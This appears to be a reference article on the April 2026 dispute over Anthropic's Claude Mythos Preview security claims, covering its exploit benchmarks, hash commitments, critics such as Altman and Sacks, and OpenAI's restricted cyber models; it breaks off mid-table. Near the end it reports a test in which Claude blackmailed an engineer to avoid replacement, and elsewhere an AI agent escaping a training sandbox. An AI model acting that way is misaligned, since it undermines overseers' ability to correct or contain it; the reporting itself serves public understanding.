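# The April 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos claims

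## What Anthropic announced about Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than any earlier model and all but the most skilled people. Largely for that reason, the company did not release the model to the public and gave it only to selected organisations, to use in securing important software. Critics responded within days. Some thought Anthropic had overstated the model's abilities. Others agreed that the model was dangerous but objected to how Anthropic talked about the danger, or suspected a commercial motive for withholding the model.

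The model's existence was already public by then. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had exposed a draft blog post about it through a misconfigured publishing system, according to *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a launch-week column in the technology newsletter Platformer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* that Fortune magazine was the first to report the leak.

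Anthropic published three texts on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) was the announcement for the general public. A technical post from the Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous skills, contained most of the numbers. The *System Card* (2026) covered the company's wider tests of the model, with seven of its more than 240 pages on computer security.

### Project Glasswing

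Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at about 50 partners.

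Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash donations. The credits give participants free use of the model and are valued at what Anthropic would otherwise have charged. After using the credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that this is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

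The donations went to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on this software, and its maintainers are often unpaid volunteers. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what the programme had found and fixed.

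### Four claims

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to do harm or gain control. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because modern systems have several layers of defence and a single flaw is seldom enough to get past all of them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about until somebody finds or uses it, so no fix, or patch, exists when it comes to light.

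With these terms it is possible to separate four claims that the later dispute often ran together:

1. Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities, zero-days included, in important software.
2. It builds working exploits for them.
3. It does both better than earlier models and better than most people.
4. It is too dangerous for general release.

A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities without being good at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. So if a critic shows that a cheap model can recognise one of the published flaws, the result is relevant to Anthropic's claims about finding flaws but not to its claims about exploiting them.

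The claim about release is a judgement about attackers, defenders and timing, which no test score can settle. The phrase "too dangerous" is Platformer's. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available, and that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread to actors who were not committed to using them safely. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rulebook for dangerous models, had not required the decision.

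### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post, describes a fairly simple search method. It used a light scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and directs its work. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies then worked in parallel, each starting from a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test any suspected vulnerability, and ended with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. A final copy read each report and discarded the trivial ones.

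Most of this work focused on memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. These errors are common in operating systems and browsers, and a standard tool detects them automatically, so false reports are easy to catch. The same team had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them proved to be real. No comparable tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in somebody without a password. The team says Mythos Preview found many of these too, but admits it could not check them with the same certainty.

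Carlini and colleagues described a handful of the flaws:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 27-year-old flaw in the handling of network connections let an outsider crash a machine from a distance.
- In FFmpeg, a library that a great many programs use to process video, a 16-year-old flaw could make the software write outside its own memory and crash.
- In FreeBSD, another operating system, a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the server.
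- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, several flaws in combination raised an ordinary user to full control of the machine.
- In an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that keeps the customers of a cloud provider apart from one another, a flaw let one customer's machine write into the memory of the host.

The five flaws differ a good deal in seriousness. Anthropic itself calls the FFmpeg flaw less than critical and doubts that anyone could easily turn it into an exploit. The OpenBSD flaw, which became the best known, lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it. The FreeBSD flaw is much worse. The age of the bugs shows that human reviewers and automated tools had missed them for a long time, but it is a poor guide to the harm they could do.

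The OpenBSD search consisted of a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that figure alone, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They put the cost of several hundred runs on FFmpeg at about $10,000.

### Building exploits

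In the announcement's most quoted result, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on Firefox, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

According to Anthropic's system card, the testers gave each model 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147, all of which Opus 4.6 had found earlier and Mozilla had since fixed in version 148. The model had to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that could copy a secret file, which ordinary code on a web page cannot do. Each model made five attempts per group, or 250 in all, so 181 successes is a rate of 72.4%. Because the models were given the flaws, the test measured their skill at exploiting flaws, not at finding them.

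According to the first footnote of the technical post, the exploits targeted a test program that imitated one part of Firefox, without the browser's process sandbox or its other protective layers. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the real browser, an attacker who takes over the part that handles a web page is still confined to the sandbox and needs at least one more flaw to get out. None of the 181 exploits would therefore have been enough on its own to take over a Firefox user's computer.

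The other detail is that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two. The online summary *Firefox 147* gives the percentages from both charts:

| Model | Full exploit, all flaws | Full or partial, all flaws | Full exploit, top two removed | Full or partial, top two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
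| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts rather than different flaws or different ways into the browser. On the harder version, Mythos Preview produced almost no full exploits, but it still reached partial control in most attempts, far more often than its predecessors. Across both versions, it turned four distinct flaws into full exploits, while Opus 4.6 did so with only one, unreliably. The newer model is more dependable at picking the best available flaw and completing the exploit, which is a real improvement but probably a narrower one than a reader who saw only "181 against 2" would have imagined.

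In a second test, the models had to find flaws themselves in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that tests software by feeding it random input and watching for crashes. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. It graded the worst result on a five-level scale, from a simple crash at level one to the attacker controlling which instructions the program runs next at level five. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level one and about 100 at level two, and each reached level three once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels three and four, and ten at level five, each on a different, fully patched project.

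People often call these ten results full takeovers, which is fair for the program under test but not necessarily for the whole computer it runs on. Ten successes in about 7,000 attempts is a low rate, but an attacker with money can make more attempts.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human help after the initial request. Another company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

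Several thousand scans of Linux turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not exploit any of them past the system's defences. It also failed to build a working exploit for the virtual machine monitor. Anthropic said that in browsers the model combined as many as four flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox. Those flaws had not yet been patched, so in April the public had only Anthropic's word for the sandbox escape, which the Firefox test had left out.

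### Comparisons with earlier models and with people

Anthropic could properly compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had given them the same tasks. Besides the two tests above, it reported results on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model receives a description of a known flaw and must reproduce it in real software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

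Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a model tested on a known flaw may have been trained on descriptions of it. In a few of their Linux trials, the model did refer to exploit guides that other people had published. They therefore turned to zero-days, which could not have been in the training data because nobody had yet described them.

Anthropic gave much less evidence for its comparison with people. Carlini and colleagues write that expert penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, said some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. According to the system card, the model also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. This evidence suggests strong professional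 skill, but it does not include a contest against human specialists under equal conditions, which a phrase like "all but the most skilled humans" would seem to call for.

Carlini and colleagues add that they did not explicitly train the model for security work, and that its skill came from general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other companies pursuing the same progress could expect to build similar models without aiming to.

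### What outsiders could check

In April, outsiders could not check most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported finding, because more than 99% had no patch yet and the company would not describe them. They could examine the few that already had patches, such as those in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. The FreeBSD flaw had a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the makers have had time to repair it, because an early description would help attackers. The usual limit is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner.

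As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its write-ups of certain vulnerabilities and exploits in the technical post, using a standard hash function called SHA-3. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string or to write a second document that gives the same one. Once a flaw is patched, the company can release the file and anyone can recompute the hash. If the strings match, Anthropic must have had exactly that file when it published the hash.

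Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that a hash shows nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty". Until Anthropic releases the documents, the hashes are a promise that it would find embarrassing to break. The post listed 15 hashes, although Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of flaws. The company committed to publishing each document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the software's makers, so the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August 2026. The 135 days had not yet started for the many flaws still waiting for review.

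Anthropic later applied the same method on a larger scale, in a public ledger that covers findings up to 2 November 2026. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash from the ledger. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than the hashes in the April post, because Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and a date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

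Anthropic extrapolated its claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities from 198 reports that its security contractors reviewed by hand. Mythos Preview had rated the severity of each flaw it found, from low to critical. The contractors agreed with the model's rating exactly in 89% of cases and came within one grade of it in 98%. Anthropic estimated that if these results held for the remaining findings, it would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, but said it could not be certain of this.

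The 198 reports are enough for a rough estimate if they resemble the rest, but they were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic first sent human reviewers the flaws it considered most severe. Anthropic also paid the reviewers, though their job was to stop bad reports from reaching maintainers, which gave them a reason to be strict. In its May update, Anthropic reported that of 1,752 reviewed findings the model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

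### The critics in April 2026

The main criticisms came within two weeks of the announcement, when most of the evidence was still under wraps:

- **7 April:** The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Platformer quoted, observed that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project.
- **Week of 7 April:** Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the "Mythos drama" a product of "self-delusion", according to telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s*. LeCun was responding to the security company AISLE, which said that small, cheap models could repeat much of Anthropic's analysis.
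- **10 April:** The podcast All-In (2026), which the investor David Sacks co-hosts, asked whether the decision to withhold the model was serious or a marketing stunt. Sacks pointed to Anthropic's earlier warnings about its models.
- **13 April:** Ottenheimer attacked the published evidence, the Firefox test above all. In Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued for discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders could verify them.
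- **13 April:** In the article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, David Lindner of the firm Contrast Security said that the industry's trouble lay in fixing flaws and had never lain in finding them. The same article reported that the investor Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power for a general release.
- **Mid-April:** The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had at first thought it too early to judge, wrote that the model was "nowhere near as scary" as it had seemed, as Mashable reported.
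- **16 April:** Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) carried the objections of Marcus Hutchins, the analyst who stopped the WannaCry attack of 2017. Hutchins was unimpressed by the OpenBSD crash and thought that flaws persist because too few people have an incentive to look for them.
- **17 April:** The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, took the danger seriously and objected to leaving such a technology to its maker's judgement alone. In an interview the same month, The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype* (2026), Schneier also said that many smaller models were just as capable.
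- **21 April:** Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, accused the company of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, as index.vn reported.

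## Sam Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, appeared on a podcast with the technology journalist Ashlee Vance. The episode, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), came out on 21 April and ran for almost an hour and a half, much of it about OpenAI's history and products.

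Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes two of Altman's remarks about Anthropic at length, crediting Business Insider. In one, Altman said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". He allowed that some of their reasons were real, because there would be legitimate safety concerns. But he thought fear-based marketing was probably the most effective justification for anyone who wanted sole control of AI "because we're the trustworthy people".

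Altman compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on your head, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". He called this "clearly incredible marketing". He also said OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

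The bomb comparison fits Project Glasswing only in part. The $100 million matches the usage credits that Anthropic pledged to give participants, although it did plan to charge them once the credits ran out. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were already in the software, some for decades. When the maintainers of OpenBSD or FFmpeg repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected, whether or not they are Anthropic customers. Altman's point about access was more accurate. Anthropic had built a tool that made old flaws easier to exploit, and it chose who could use the tool to check their own code.

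Altman's charge combines three claims: that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that fear helps sell its product, and that fear serves to justify control by a few. Each needs its own evidence, and any could be true without the others.

### Exaggeration and the argument from motive

Neowin presented Altman as unconvinced by Anthropic's claims, but in the remarks it quoted, he did not dispute any particular result or give a reason to think the model was weaker than Anthropic said. He argued instead that Anthropic's warnings deserve less belief because the company gains when people are afraid. David Sacks had made a similar charge on the All-In podcast eleven days earlier.

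A company's motive for issuing a warning can make the warning weaker evidence, but it cannot show that the warning is false. Suppose, for illustration, that you think a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A company with nothing to gain would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise your estimate to 90%. A company that profits from fear would issue the warning 90% of the time in either case, so its warning should leave your estimate at 50%. To push the estimate lower, a critic would have to show that the company is more likely to warn about harmless models than about dangerous ones, and Altman did not argue that.

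The argument also applies only to claims that rest on Anthropic's word. Most of them did in April, so suspicion was reasonable then. But the argument didn't apply to the OpenBSD flaw, which anyone could look up, and it matters less each time a maintainer confirms a flaw or an outsider runs a test.

Readers can also use a company's motive to decide where to look for exaggeration. A company that wants to impress will choose its most striking number and put the qualifications lower down. Anthropic's figure of 181 Firefox exploits fits that pattern, with the missing sandbox explained in a footnote.

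### Altman's own interest

Altman had as much to gain from doubt about Anthropic as Anthropic had from fear of Mythos. According to *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a Platformer column from the week before the podcast, both companies were expected to go public, possibly within the year. Anthropic's latest reported revenue was $30 billion a year, against $25 billion for OpenAI. The column's writer disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic.

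The same column covered a memo to OpenAI's staff from its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. Dresser wrote that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by $8 billion by counting money that it passes on to Amazon and Google. Platformer noted that American accounting standards allow both companies' methods, and it could not confirm the size of the gap. Altman's podcast remarks about fear and control repeated Dresser's memo almost point for point, so they reflected the company's position, though he may well have believed them too.

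The charge is awkward for Altman because he has also warned about the dangers of AI. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. On 10 April 2026, hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked for calmer rhetoric. Platformer wrote that the request was unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI. The technology site Gizmodo made much the same comment about Dresser's memo.

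This inconsistency does not refute the charge, since OpenAI and Anthropic could both be using fear to sell. But Altman cannot easily treat talk of danger alone as a sign of marketing unless he meant his own warnings as marketing too.

By September, accusations of hidden motives had spread well beyond the two companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a wave of social-media posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. According to Johnston, industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation for their own reasons, though well-funded groups on the other side deserve scepticism too. Motives are little help in deciding who is right when everyone in a dispute has something to gain.

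### Fear as a sales pitch

The claim that fear sells is easier to believe. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the general case for it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio argues that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into an expensive technology with a speculative business model, and that only something extraordinarily powerful could justify such sums. Warnings that AI might end civilisation make it sound that powerful, and customers may conclude that it can handle everyday tasks such as office email. Serazio counts the warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", but accepts that the risks can be real.

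Anyone who sells protection has to describe a threat, and the description helps the sale whether or not it is accurate. A locksmith who opens your front door with a hairpin will probably sell you a new lock without exaggerating how bad the old one was.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic gained from the Mythos warnings. They reached people with money and power. Platformer relayed reports that Trump administration officials had urged Wall Street banks to test the model and that British financial regulators were rushing to assess its risks. But Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from nearly all its potential customers, so most of the benefit would have had to come through its other models, its reputation or its value to investors.

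The $30 billion revenue figure doesn't measure that benefit, because it was already circulating within a week of the launch. According to Gizmodo, Dresser attributed Anthropic's lead among business customers to its advantage in coding, which is probably a better explanation than fear.

Serazio has no sales figures either. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so AI companies seem to prefer a cheerful message when they pay for advertising. A bank choosing security software may respond to a different pitch from a television audience, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

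Six days after Serazio's article, the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), in which he considers three explanations of this general kind. In these accounts, AI companies talk of catastrophe to make their product sound impressive, to distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander calls all three clearly false.

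Much of the evidence on this charge concerns who gives the warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Some researchers have left AI companies at a heavy financial cost. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

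Alexander adds that the executives' warnings predate their companies. Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence and human survival in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. Alexander also thinks these schemes would be "incredibly dumb".

This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says about AI in general, but it is less useful for judging the claims about Mythos Preview. The survey was about human extinction, not whether one model could break into a browser. A person who has feared AI since 2013 may also be quick to see danger in a new result, and may exaggerate it sincerely.

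Alexander denies that companies made up the danger for gain, while Serazio argues that the warnings help sales whatever the companies intend. These claims could both be true, in which case Anthropic's warnings were sincere and also worked as marketing.

### Control by a few

Altman's claim about control can be read as describing effects or intentions. It was correct about effects in the spring of 2026, when roughly 50 organisations picked by Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. Bruce Schneier and his co-author had objected to the same arrangement. In September the journalist Matthew Petti broadened the complaint in the Reason article *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), arguing that fear of superintelligence was making AI less transparent and more consolidated. Reason is a libertarian magazine that does not sell AI models, so the point does not depend on trusting a competitor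 of Anthropic.

In the quoted remarks, Altman offered no evidence for his claim about intentions and did not name the people who he said had long wanted control. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had rejected the same charge earlier, when Dresser made it. Platformer reported that Brundage asked OpenAI's leaders to stop caricaturing Anthropic at a time when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

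Amodei's years at OpenAI provide similar evidence. In 2017, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired Page Hedley as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to the executives that AI companies might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. This proposal is quite different from seeking control for one company, though a coalition of AI companies is still a small group.

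A few companies could end up in control even without anyone exaggerating or acting cynically, if Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is right. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticizes a strategy that Alexander wants to keep open, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it as late as they dare. Buterin accepts that its supporters are trying hard to do right. But he argues that the plan is no different in practice from an openly domineering one, because in both a group decides that it is the good side and must build powerful AI first.

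Whether such control is justified depends partly on how dangerous the models are. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the wider quarrel as a disagreement about what the danger is. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei feared that powerful capabilities would spread faster than companies or governments could contain them. Axios placed Altman in between, trying to keep the advantages of openness and also build an emergency brake for the most advanced models.

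### OpenAI's own restricted models

OpenAI has held models back too. In 2019 it released its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smaller versions. Five days after the podcast, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because it was unsure how the release would affect society. He wrote that, in retrospect, this was obviously "a misplaced worry". But it led OpenAI to what it calls iterative deployment, releasing AI step by step so that society can get used to each level of capability.

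GPT-2 is a fair precedent for suspecting that Anthropic was mistaken about Mythos Preview, but a poor reason to doubt its sincerity. Altman treats OpenAI's fear in 2019 as an honest mistake, but he had not suggested on the podcast that Anthropic's might be one too. Anthropic could also point to working exploits against particular programs, whereas OpenAI was worried about effects it could not yet foresee.

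In the same statement, Altman wrote that power over AI should lie with people at large and not with a handful of companies. He also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of its users' freedom for the sake of "resilience", his word for society's defences against new risks. Eleven days later, on 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced a restricted model of its own. This was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its newest model for security work. The terms are in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

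| Version | Who could use it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | General work, under standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure, under stricter verification | Specialised work, such as authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems |

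From 1 June, individual users of the most permissive models had to turn on extra protection against account theft. Even vetted users could not get help with stealing passwords or deploying malware. OpenAI described the recipients of GPT-5.5-Cyber by role but did not list them. The companies quoted in the announcement, including Cisco, Intel and Snyk, spoke mainly about GPT-5.5 and the broader Trusted Access programme. Cisco was also a launch partner of Project Glasswing.

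Altman's joke about picking your customers therefore applied to OpenAI within 16 days of the podcast. The two policies still differed, because Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public altogether, while the public could already use GPT-5.5, the model underlying GPT-5.5-Cyber, with safeguards. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in outside tests. OpenAI said it had mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

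In April, OpenAI had also opened an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers, Neowin reported. Axios judged OpenAI's approach more open than Anthropic's in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). To that extent, Altman's promise to err towards broader releases was accurate.

OpenAI's policy counts against the idea that the danger was mostly marketing. If OpenAI had believed that, it would have had little reason to vet its users, monitor them and refuse some of their requests. It might have imposed these restrictions for publicity, but then it was using the sales method that Altman had mocked.

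### The November proposal

Altman kept returning to the subject of control. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people controlled AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took this to be a reference to Amodei. By September, Altman was naming both losing control of AI and concentrating too much power as dangers, according to Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026).

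On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

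The proposal is compatible with what Altman said in April, when he conceded that some safety concerns were real and complained about who gets to use AI. A limit on capability restricts what companies build, so a company could accept one and still sell everything below it to anybody. In the proposal's text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

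This looks like a larger change for Brockman. Hedley recalled that when Brockman heard the idea of a coalition in 2017, he kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

The tone is harder to reconcile with the April remarks. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that in September, when an AI agent broke out of a sandbox used for training, OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time and had lost ground to competitors as a result. A rival could call this fear-based marketing by a company that was itself planning to sell shares, and would have about as much evidence as Altman had in April. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) made the opposite criticism, calling the proposal a fancy way of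 saying that there are no limits.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they asked for an agreement among AI companies. Unless outsiders help set and enforce the limits, those decisions would stay with the kind of small group Altman had warned about in April.

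## David Sacks's argument from Anthropic's past warnings

On the All-In podcast in April, David Sacks also accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, but he based the charge on the company's past warnings, which he said had come to nothing. In the same episode, he said the warning about Mythos Preview was probably real.

Sacks was no longer the White House's "AI Czar" in April 2026, though Ingram calls him that in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. Reuters reported on 26 March that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts that makes recommendations. An administration official confirmed the change to The Daily Signal, which noted that Sacks had been a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of service.

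### What Sacks said in April 2026

Sacks said that Anthropic was very good at two things, releasing products and scaring people, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). He said that whenever the company launched a model, it also released a study of the worst the technology could do. He allowed that Anthropic might be sincere, but saw "a proven pattern of using fear" to market new products.

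He then made an exception for computer security, where he thought the warning was "more on the real side", because a model that gets better at coding also gets better at finding bugs, some of which are vulnerabilities, and at combining several vulnerabilities into an exploit. He put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about six months behind, so he thought companies had about that long to find and patch old flaws with the new tools. If they did, he expected no doomsday. He even thought the fear might help by getting people to act.

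Sacks was less balanced on X that month. He wrote that a growing number of people were wondering whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf", and that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats did not materialise. Headlines and short reports often repeated the accusation without the concession. *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* (Tangermann), for example, quotes only the X post. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes the concession at length and presents Sacks as a critic who took the model seriously.

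Sacks's co-host Chamath Palihapitiya was the main sceptic on the episode, calling the announcement "mostly theater". He recalled OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019, when Dario Amodei still worked there, and said that a sophisticated hacker could probably do the same things with the older Claude Opus. He also argued that if the flaws were so easy to find, patching them all would take years, and that a company truly afraid of disaster would have invited airlines and nuclear plant operators into Project Glasswing. If anything, a long patching period would be a reason to worry more. Gary Marcus also went back to GPT-2 in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He described the routine as "scare, hype, release" and said the people behind it include Amodei and Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement and are now at Anthropic.

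### When a past warning counts as a false alarm

Unlike Altman's argument from motive, Sacks's argument depends on Anthropic's record, because it holds that the company has raised too many false alarms. A past warning counts against Anthropic only if the company predicted something that then failed to happen. Even then, if it failed to happen because people heard the warning and removed the danger, the warning worked.

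Under the test that Sacks set on X, Anthropic could lose credibility for a warning that helped. On the podcast, he hoped that companies would take the warning seriously, patch their software and avoid a disaster. If they did, the threats would not materialise, and Anthropic would fail the test.

Sacks also collected his examples poorly. He said he had asked Grok, the chatbot of Anthropic's competitor xAI, for cases in which Anthropic had used scare tactics. Such a request returns only cases that fit the charge. To measure how often Anthropic raised false alarms, he would have needed all of its warnings, including any that came true, and the launches that came with no warning.

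### The blackmail study

Sacks's favourite example was a 2025 experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. He called it "embarrassing to the level of being a hoax".

Anthropic first published the result in its safety report on Claude Opus 4, which Nolan (2025) covered that May in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. The testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also encouraged it to think about long-term consequences of its actions. They had built the scenario so that its only realistic options were to accept replacement or try blackmail, and in most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

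A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the rates for five of them:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
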